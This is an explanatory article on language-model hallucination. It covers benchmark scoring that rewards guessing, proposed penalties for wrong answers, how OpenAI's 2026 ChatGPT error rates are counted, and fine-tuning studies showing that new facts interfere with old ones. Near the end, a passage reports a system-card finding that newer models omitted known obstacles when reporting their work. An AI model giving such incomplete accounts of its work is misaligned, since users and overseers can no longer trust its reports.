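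Developers use these scores to choose data, model designs and training methods, so they can make a model more prone to guessing without intending to. The review of benchmarks shows that the scoring favours guessing, but not how much of the models' guessing this causes, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The explanation is also rather convenient for a developer, because it puts part of the blame on other people's tests. In spring 2025 OpenAI used its own hallucination tests mainly to track progress rather than to block releases, and nobody outside the company required it to do so.

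OpenAI's own models show that a developer can resist the incentive to guess. In its 2025 post, OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. For the *Nature* version, the researchers ran much the same comparison, once with the questions alone and once after telling the models that wrong answers carried no penalty.

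| SimpleQA run | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| OpenAI's post | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Rerun, plain questions | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Rerun, plain questions | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Rerun, no penalty stated to model | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| Rerun, no penalty stated to model | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

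On accuracy alone, the older o4-mini scores higher than the newer GPT-5-mini in both runs with plain questions, although about three quarters of o4-mini's answers are false. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini. The last row shows that GPT-5-mini's caution disappeared when the instructions set no penalty for guessing. Most of its improvement was in when it answered, and it seems to have been able to answer no more of the questions correctly than o4-mini.

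### What a wrong answer should cost

Kalai and colleagues propose to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is positive exactly when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2, which the *Nature* version corrects.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 75% the average is zero, and at 70% it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model scores better by abstaining. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, and 0.9 means a penalty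 of 9. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary scoring, with no penalty for wrong answers.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in several Indian entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose two less familiar changes. Tests would use an "open rubric", meaning that the instructions state the penalty, and the main benchmarks would adopt such penalties instead of leaving them to specialized hallucination tests. A model could then use the instructions to decide whether to guess.

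To see what difference the scoring makes, they tested a simple remedy on four large models in February 2026. The model answers a question twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives the results on SimpleQA when the question didn't mention scoring. The last column is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which is the score when each wrong answer loses 1 point.

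| Model | Right, without and with the remedy | Right minus wrong, without and with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 43, 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 5, 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 2, 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 7, 14 |

The figures imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14%. Anyone choosing by accuracy would still reject the remedy for all four models, but anyone who subtracted 1 point for each wrong answer would adopt it.

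When the questions stated the scoring, the remedy helped at every penalty above zero. At zero, the researchers used a different remedy, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains, and that also helped. The table also shows that a penalty favors the remedy even when the model isn't told about the penalty. Stating a 1-point penalty had a smaller benefit without the remedy, raising GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 and Gemini 3 Pro's only from 43 to 46.

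### AA-Omniscience and the trouble with denominators

A public test already deducts points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions on 42 economically relevant topics, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis puts to new models. The main result, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining leaves it unchanged. This is the proposed rule with t = 0.5, so a model improves its expected score by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

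When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0. Anthropic's models did well because of their low hallucination rates, while the results of OpenAI's and xAI's models were due more to accuracy. By April 2026, the highest accuracy on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 57%, for GPT-5.5, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. In a more recent Artificial Analysis ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion weights, surprisingly has the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. The runner-up is at 12%.

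That result makes sense only given how the rate is defined. Jackson and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that were not right, including abstentions. The rate therefore measures how often a model says something false when it doesn't give the right answer. MiniCPM5-1B presumably gets very few questions right and declines nearly all the others, so it gives hardly any wrong answers.

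Other sources divide the same wrong answers by all questions, or by the questions the model tried to answer. This choice changes the error rate a lot, as the SimpleQA rerun with plain questions shows.

| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Questions attempted | 78.9% | 56.5% |
| Responses that were not right | 96.7% | 24.8% |

Each figure for GPT-5-mini could appear in a headline as its hallucination rate. The first is the most useful for estimating how many false answers a batch of questions will produce. The second, which is more than twice as high, is closer to what matters to someone deciding whether to believe an answer.

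AA-Omniscience's definition of hallucination rate can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on 60. Its hallucination rate is 20/80, or 25%. A new version learns the answers to 50 of the 60 questions the old one abstained on. It still gives 20 wrong answers but now abstains on only 10 questions, so its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%. The index, which divides by all questions, correctly rises from 0 to 50.

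Penalties of this kind have begun to reach the main rankings, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers AA-Omniscience under factuality. The previous year's edition noted that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to catch on. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate).

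Accuracy counts double in the combined score, but the score still discourages wild guesses. If both parts count in proportion to their weights, a model that gets half the questions right, gets a quarter wrong and abstains on the rest gains from answering one more question only when its chance of being right is above two thirds. For a model that gets 20% right and splits the rest evenly between errors and abstentions, the break-even point is a little under one half. The penalty for guessing therefore depends on the model's other answers, so a model could hardly adjust to it. An open rubric would avoid this problem.

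### Whether a model can tell what it doesn't know

Changing the scoring would help little if a model cannot estimate how likely it is to be right. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, have found at least a rough internal signal of this. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's March 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes internal features, or patterns of activity, that are active by default and lead the model to decline a question. Familiar names activate other features, which suppress the refusal. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

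The same signal can misfire without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. According to Anthropic, the familiar name suppressed the refusal even though the model didn't know the particular fact. *Do I Know This Entity?*, by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, had reported similar signals for familiar names in Google's Gemma 2 models. Recognizing a name is poor evidence of knowing a birthday, which may be why models are so prone to errors about people with a modest public profile. A model is more likely to decline a question about someone whose name it doesn't recognize.

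In the SimpleQA rerun, when GPT-5-mini was given only the questions, it was right on about 43% of those it chose to answer. When the instructions set no penalty for wrong answers, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points. Right answers rose by 5.8 points and wrong ones by 55.9, so only about 9% of the additional answers were right. This suggests that the model had been fairly good at choosing which questions to skip. It had still answered too many, since it got more than half of them wrong.

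Larger models were overconfident as well. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models in the 2026 experiment had negative scores without the remedy. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough, and would have scored higher by declining every question. This is the best evidence for the objection that models don't estimate their own uncertainty accurately. The remedy only partly addresses that objection, because it uses disagreement between two answers as a sign of doubt and so misses an error when a model gives the same false answer twice.

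OpenAI replies that it can be easier for a model to recognize its limits than to answer correctly. A small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate whether its answer is likely to be right. MiniCPM5-1B's score fits this argument, though it also shows how easy such a score can be to achieve. Kalai and colleagues' preprint proposes a stricter standard, "behavioral calibration", under which a model should answer when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstain otherwise. Testers can check this by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds. The model doesn't have to state its confidence as a percentage, which can mislead anyway. For example, a model that gets every answer wrong and states 0% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated but useless.

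Training can also teach a model to decline questions, with its own risks for the questions it used to answer correctly.

### What abstaining costs and what it leaves untouched

A chatbot that often says "I don't know" is less useful, and people may prefer one that always answers. Whether the abstentions are worthwhile depends on how many right and wrong answers they replace. In the 2026 experiment, the remedy removed 7 right answers and about 30 wrong ones per 100 questions from GPT-5, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. For Gemini 3 Pro, which could answer more of the questions correctly, it removed about 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones, so a wrong answer would have to do a little over half as much harm as a right one does good for the remedy to be worthwhile.

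Kalai and colleagues answer that no single threshold suits every question, since misstating what an acronym stands for does less harm than misstating an elevator's capacity limit. A test can solve this problem by stating the penalty for a wrong answer, but they admit that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. In practice the developer has to choose one for them, and a good score on tests that state the penalty doesn't guarantee a sensible choice. The proposed scoring also recognizes only right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", with no place for degrees of vagueness. A person who half remembers Kalai's birthday, for example, can say that it is in autumn, which is true and possibly useful.

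Hallucinations are not inevitable, though some researchers and journalists have concluded that they are. The theorems apply only to models that stay close to the probabilities in their training text. The preprint gives the example of a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is a very limited chatbot. The preprint also cites work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and by Kalavasis and colleagues, showing that for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

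Better scoring could make invented facts rarer without anyone having to report each one. But it adds no knowledge, and it works only when the model is unsure. A model may be 99% confident of an outdated fact, such as the name of a prime minister who has since lost office. With a confidence threshold of t = 0.9, it would still give the outdated name, because at that level of confidence answering has a higher expected score than abstaining.

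## ChatGPT's error rates across the updates of 2026

OpenAI changed the models behind ChatGPT several times in 2026. With the larger updates it published system cards, which describe a model's safeguards and test results, including how often the model states something false. Many of the test questions come from real ChatGPT conversations, so they resemble ordinary use more closely than a quiz such as SimpleQA does. OpenAI reported successive reductions in errors from May to early October. On 29 October, however, it gave free users a revised model that made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier.

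### Each claim and its baseline

On 5 May OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, which was then ChatGPT's default model. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, according to Signal and Syntax's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026). On 6 August OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.6 Sol on the paid Plus and Pro plans and with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna on the Free and Go plans. The system card for that update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives the reduction in error rate for each model.

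GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed in September, at first outside ordinary chats. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor. In October, OpenAI added Sol to ordinary chats on the paid plans and Luna to those on Free and Go, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users, Adds New 'Intelligent UI'*. The results for Luna in the table come from Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

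| Date (2026) | New model | Baseline | Reported change in errors | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5% fewer false claims | High-stakes |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 60% lower | All three sets |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | Over 60% lower | High-stakes |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 30% lower | The other two sets |
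| September | GPT-6 Sol | Its predecessor | About half as many mistakes | Conversations with errors that users flagged |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | Lower | Six measures |
| 29 October | GPT-6 Luna, revised | GPT-6 Luna (7 October) | Higher | Six measures |

These reductions can't reliably be multiplied together, because the September figure comes from different questions and the baselines may not be the models measured in the earlier comparisons. If they could, a cut of 52.5% followed by one of 60% would leave 19% of GPT-5.3 Instant's false claims on high-stakes questions, and another halving would leave less than 10%. Tables in the August card list the original GPT-5.5 Instant and its May and June revisions as three separate models. OpenAI generally compares a new model with the latest version of an older one, so the August baseline may not be the model it had praised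 on 5 May. There were also two models called GPT-5.6 Sol in August, because the July version stayed in use in the coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work, so GPT-6 Sol's "predecessor" could be either one.

### How OpenAI counts false statements

For the August card, OpenAI used three sets of prompts. The factuality-heavy set represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. The user-flagged set contains conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error, with identifying details removed. The high-stakes set contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A question about the birthday of Marta Ellingvik, the invented organist, could appear in the factuality-heavy set, but it could enter the user-flagged set only if a user noticed the wrong date and reported it.

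A second language model, which can search the web, checks the answers for factual errors. OpenAI then calculates the share of claims that contain an error and the share of answers with at least one, which gives six rates for the three sets. OpenAI chose prompts on which a model is likely to hallucinate. Such prompts make differences between models easier to detect, but OpenAI warns that the rates "do not reflect production prevalence", meaning how common errors are in everyday use.

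The automatic grader can make mistakes too. If it misses the same proportion of errors in every model's answers, the relative reduction is still correct, but marking true claims as false distorts it. Suppose the old model gets 1% of its claims wrong and the new one 0.4%, and the grader also marks 0.5% of the true claims as false. The measured rates are then about 1.5% and 0.9%, so a real reduction of 60% looks like one of 40%. Some claims are also hard to grade. If the grader finds no page about Ellingvik's birthday, the measured error rate depends on whether unsupported dates count as errors.

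The two rates also don't measure how much the model got right. A model could improve both by leaving out whatever it was unsure of, since "I don't know" contains no false claim. (AA-Omniscience counts abstentions separately for this reason.) When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025, it published a third figure, the number of correct claims per answer, in its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

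| Model | False claims | Answers with a major false claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

OpenAI lists GPT-5-thinking as the successor to o3, and GPT-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o. GPT-5-thinking's share of false claims was 65% lower than o3's, and it gave nearly as many correct claims per answer, so the drop did not come from saying much less. GPT-5-main's share of false claims was only about a quarter lower than GPT-4o's, and it also gave 13% fewer correct claims.

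### From false claims to false answers

A 60% reduction could mean the share of false claims fell from 10% to 4%, or from 1% to 0.4%. The effect on answers depends on the starting rate and on how many claims an answer contains.

As calculated earlier, if 1% of claims are false, about 18% of answers with 20 independent claims contain an error. If 0.4% are false, the share falls to about 8% (1 − 0.996²⁰). The share of answers with an error therefore falls by 58%, while the share of false claims falls by 60%.

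The two reductions differ more at higher error rates. If the share of false claims falls by 60%, from 10% to 4%, the share of answers with an error falls by only 36%, from 88% to 56%. The second reduction is smaller because most of the old answers contained several false claims, and many of the new ones still contain one.

Shorter answers are also less likely to contain an error. van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, reports that answers with at least one error were about 68% less common with the August version of Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, a somewhat larger reduction than the roughly 60% in the system card. But OpenAI had also tuned Sol to be more direct. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, its answers averaged 1,514 characters, compared with 1,922 for GPT-5.5 Instant. In the example above, an answer shortened by the same proportion would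 make about 16 claims instead of 20. With 0.4% of claims false, about 6% of such answers would contain an error, which is 66% below the original 18%. Shorter answers could therefore explain the difference between the two reported reductions, though the figures may instead come from different prompt sets.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, and they probably aren't. In the GPT-5 chart, o3 made roughly nine claims per answer, and 12.7% of them were false. If the errors were independent, about 70% of its answers would contain at least one. OpenAI found a major false claim in only 22%. Part of the gap is due to OpenAI leaving out minor errors. Errors also tend to cluster, because one false statement can lead to others. Clustering leaves more answers free of errors, but it also gives a reader who finds one error in an answer good reason to distrust the rest.

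### One model, two sets of figures

Comparing error rates from different system cards is risky, even for the same model. In OpenAI's original chart, 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were false, and 4.8% of its answers contained a major false claim. In the later GPT-5.2 card, according to Aigazine, the same model's rates are 1.1% and 7.3%. The first rate is about a quarter of the original figure, but the second is about 50% higher. OpenAI had most likely changed the questions, the grader or the rules for counting. In its August 2026 card, OpenAI warns readers not to compare the safety scores with those in older cards, because graders and datasets change.

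Figures from the same card are a better guide, and by those figures GPT-5.1 was a step back from GPT-5.

| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The rise from 7.3% to 8.8% might well be chance if each model gave 2,000 answers, but probably isn't if each gave 5,000. Aigazine reports the number only as thousands of prompts.

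OpenAI then used GPT-5.1 as the baseline for GPT-5.2 and announced that answers with errors were 30% less common, according to AI News. The figures in the table give a reduction of 34% from GPT-5.1 but only 21% from GPT-5. Developers normally compare a model with its immediate predecessor, but after a bad release, part of the measured improvement is a recovery of lost accuracy.

Anthropic's and Google's published figures can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's error rates, because outsiders cannot run other models on OpenAI's collection of users' conversations. In its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic divided answers to factual questions into correct, incorrect and unsure, so readers can tell whether a model knows more or is only more cautious. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and 70.5% on Google's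 own FACTS tests. Accuracy scores alone don't show whether the model got the other questions wrong or declined them, but the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues suggests that Gemini 3 Pro mostly got them wrong.

### Test sets made of old failures

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the user-flagged set, which is a collection of its failures, includes questions that it usually gets right. The model will get many of these right on another attempt even if it has not improved. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

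Suppose an old model answers 1,000 questions. It always gets 100 of them wrong, and has a one in ten chance of getting each of the other 900 wrong. In one run it misses the 100 hard questions and about 90 of the others, and the testers keep those 190 questions as a test set. When the same model answers them again, it misses the 100 hard questions and about nine of the other 90. Its errors have fallen from 190 to about 109, or by about 43%, although the model has not changed.

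The remedy is to compare new answers from both models to the same questions. OpenAI appears to do this, since it compares the new model's error rate with GPT-5.5 Instant's on the same prompts rather than with a record of past failures.

Fresh answers do not remove all of the bias, because the test set still concentrates on the old model's particular weaknesses. For example, a new model that is no better overall could also have 100 of the 1,000 questions that it always fails, but a random 100, and the same one in ten chance of failing each of the others.

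| Test questions | Old model's errors on a fresh run | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 questions | 190 | 190 |
| The 190 that the old model once got wrong | 109 | 36 |

On the saved questions, the new model seems to make two thirds fewer errors. With real models, many of the same questions are probably hard for both, which makes the difference smaller. But even if half of the hard questions are the same, the new model makes about 69 errors, 37% fewer than the old one.

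To avoid this bias, testers need questions chosen without regard to either model's mistakes. OpenAI's factuality-heavy set comes closest, and the August results suggest that the bias was small. Sol's error rates fell by roughly 60% on both the factuality-heavy and the user-flagged sets, and Luna's fell by roughly 30% on both. If selection had greatly inflated the improvement, the reduction should have been larger on the user-flagged set. OpenAI also collected the flagged conversations from users of its "prior models", so the bias works against GPT-5.5 Instant only to the extent that the failures were its own.

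The September claim that GPT-6 Sol makes half as many mistakes is harder to judge. According to Help Net Security, the evaluation used only conversations in which users had flagged errors, so some of the halving may come from the choice of questions. OpenAI kept testing on such conversations in October, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a separate section on them. They are worth testing because the errors bothered someone, but users can flag only the errors they notice. Someone who believes an invented birthday will not report it, so the set probably contains too few of the most convincing errors.

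### The October revision of Luna

On 29 October OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Luna in ChatGPT with a revised version meant to give shorter answers and flatter users less. Free, Go and logged-out users received it, while Plus and Pro subscribers get it only when they run out of GPT-6 messages. In a system card addendum published the same day, OpenAI reported that the revised model had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six measures, though lower rates than GPT-5.6 Luna in August.

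The six measures may be the two rates for each of the August card's three prompt sets. If so, each pair of rates comes from the same answers, so the six are not independent confirmations. Infobae points out that OpenAI shows the rates only in a chart, without numbers in the text, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. OpenAI did publish figures for the health tests, and a higher score is better on all of them.

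| Test | Luna, 7 October | Luna, 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The average answer shrank by about 12%, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. Long answers tend to score better on HealthBench because they have more chances to include something the graders look for, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. In August it deducted 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. If it used the same rule in October, the revised Luna lost 2.3 fewer points to the adjustment than the earlier version did, and its unadjusted HealthBench score fell by about 4.5 points. The usual effect of shorter answers therefore doesn't fully explain the loss that remains after the adjustment. The drop on MentalHealthBench is about twice what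 chance would typically produce, assuming that both versions' scores are equally uncertain.

Shorter answers should also have reduced the share of answers with an error, because each answer has fewer claims that can be false. If the number of claims per answer fell by 12%, as the length did, the share of claims that were false must have risen by at least 13% or so for the share of answers with an error to rise at all.

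On OpenAI's test prompts, the revised Luna made errors in a larger share of its answers than the older version did. The share of false claims also rose, but that could happen without any new errors. Cutting three correct claims from an answer with 20 claims, one of them false, raises its error rate from 5% to 5.9%, but it doesn't change the share of answers that contain an error.

The cause is unclear. Fine-tuning a model for tone and length changes weights that it also uses for facts, so it could plausibly have reduced accuracy unintentionally. The case resembles the update behind the GPT-4o rollback, except that OpenAI was now training against flattery, and factual errors increased along with the change in tone.

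OpenAI knew about the increase when it released the revision. After the GPT-4o incident, it had promised to disclose such limitations, which it did in the addendum, but it had promised only to consider blocking a launch over hallucinations. Still, the company evidently decided that the new style was worth some loss of accuracy. Users can't easily judge that trade-off because the release note had no sample conversations or comparative results on flattery, as the specialist site Mixed noted, according to Infobae.

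GPT-5.6 Luna, the August version, had a length-adjusted HealthBench score of 53.3, compared with 50.4 for the version of 7 October. Its answers averaged 1,567 characters, less than half the length of its successor's. If the two cards measured health answers in the same way, the October model made fewer factual errors but did worse on health questions once OpenAI allowed for length.

OpenAI's next system card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers new versions of Sol and of Astra, the company's largest model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the card's finding that both were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. Neither error rate would detect this problem, because a report that leaves out a known obstacle can mislead the user even if every claim in it is true.

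### GPT-4 in 2023: changed behavior or lost ability

Users were complaining that updates had made ChatGPT worse long before OpenAI published a result showing this. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, tested the complaint in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* They gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. They asked each version to think step by step and decide whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

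Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied within days in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". When they tried composite numbers, the March version usually called those prime as well. The June version had mainly switched its default guess from "prime" to "not prime". The programming test had a similar flaw. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as written, and the test did not check whether the code inside was correct.

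Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability (what it can do with suitable prompting) from its behavior (what it does with a particular prompt). Fine-tuning can change behavior greatly with little effect on capability. They accepted that a change in behavior can still harm users, whose prompts and programs may stop working.

Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their test and still found that GPT-4's accuracy fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the decline to GPT-4 less often following the instruction to think step by step. This supports the critics' distinction, since a model that skips the working may still be able to do it. But the June version was still worse at the task as users would have posed it.

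OpenAI's error rates for Luna also measure behavior. GPT-5-mini's error rate on SimpleQA depended heavily on the instructions, and the revised Luna may likewise be able to give the right answer to a differently worded question. If so, further fine-tuning might restore the lost accuracy without teaching the model any new facts. Until then, someone who asks the free version a question once and trusts the reply is more likely to get a false answer than they were three weeks earlier, at least on questions like those in OpenAI's tests.

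## Fine-tuning on new facts, and training a model to say it does not know

Experiments since 2024 have found that fine-tuning a model on the right answers to questions it gets wrong can lead it to give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. This could happen, for example, if a developer collected ten thousand birthdays that its model gets wrong and fine-tuned the model until it got them all right.

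### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. Their short-answer questions came from a public database of facts. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question ten times, each time after four different sample questions with answers. Each time, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 others chosen partly at random.

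| Category | The model's answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Most likely answer never right, but a random pick sometimes is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
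| Unknown | Never right in 170 tries | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. It learned the known facts faster than the unknown ones. Accuracy on the test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the set made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes, the model had learned the whole set and its test accuracy had fallen, with larger falls for sets that contained more unknown facts.

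A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all facts in the set) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all facts in the set)

When half the facts in the fine-tuning set were unknown to the model, learning them lowered its accuracy from 43.0% to 38.8%. When the researchers trained the model only on unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known facts was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

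The damage extended to kinds of questions that weren't in the training set. Learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company, though unknown facts had less than half as large an effect on such questions as on the kinds in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning to give answers it had no basis for.

They recommend stopping training early or removing the unknown facts from the dataset. Both work, but neither helps a developer who wants to teach the model those facts.

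### Why learning about Bergadena disturbs Milan

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat the same errors as forgetting. By "hallucination" they mean a wrong answer to a question that the model got right before fine-tuning, a much narrower definition than usual. They fine-tuned a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on highly known facts held out of training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained it on only the known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning in itself did not cause the drop.

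The researchers compared three explanations. The model might be learning to guess, as the earlier study suggested. It might have too little capacity to store the new facts without losing old ones. Or the new facts might interfere with old facts that the model represents similarly.

To tell these explanations apart, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined tokens from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds of fact completely. A habit of guessing should do about the same damage with either kind, because both train the model to answer questions about places it has never encountered. A shortage of room should also affect both.

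Training on a million facts about places with realistic-sounding names lowered accuracy on the held-out facts by 39 points, while training on a million facts about random labels lowered it by at most 4. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model was liable to put Milan there too. Replacing the real countries with invented or random ones changed almost nothing, so the damage depended on the names of the places and hardly at all on the answers.

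The researchers also made intermediate kinds of names by replacing one or two tokens with random ones. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
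|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two random tokens | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one random token | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that stores each place as a list of numbers k (its key) and each country as a list u. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the model's score for Greece when the key is Bergadena's. It also changes the score of any country y for Milan, by

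η × ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

Here η is the size of the training step, ū is the average of the countries' lists weighted by the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets are dot products, which measure overlap. When y is Greece, the first overlap is normally positive, so Milan's score for Greece rises in proportion to how much the keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap. Each such change is tiny, but the changes add up over many new facts, and the model no longer answers that Milan is in Italy once another country's score overtakes Italy's.

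This account predicts that the model will lose facts with a narrow lead over the alternatives first, and it did. Accuracy on maybe known facts fell from about 64% to 43%, a larger loss than on highly known ones. The account is less accurate about the amount of damage, which it says should grow with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old fact. Given the similarities in the table, a million random labels should do far more damage than 10,000 name-like places, but they did less. Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative, and it is best read as explaining why some kinds of name do more damage than others.

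The experiment doesn't quite rule out the habit of guessing as an explanation either, because random labels are easy to recognize and the model could have learned to guess only about them. Still, interference explains the graded results much better. Interference is a problem for anyone correcting real errors, because the names of real people and places resemble other names, as Ellingvik's resembles those of many other Norwegians.

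### Learning the new facts without losing the old ones

The researchers' main remedy is self-distillation, which uses an earlier copy of the model to restrain the training of the current one. They first train the model for one pass on known facts only, so that it learns the question format, and save a frozen copy, called the teacher. They then train the model on all 16,000 facts, using the sum of two penalties. The first is the ordinary penalty for giving the correct next token too low a probability. The second grows as the model's probabilities for each token move away from the teacher's. The model can still learn that Bergadena is in Greece, but the second penalty discourages the other changes to its predictions that come with learning that fact.

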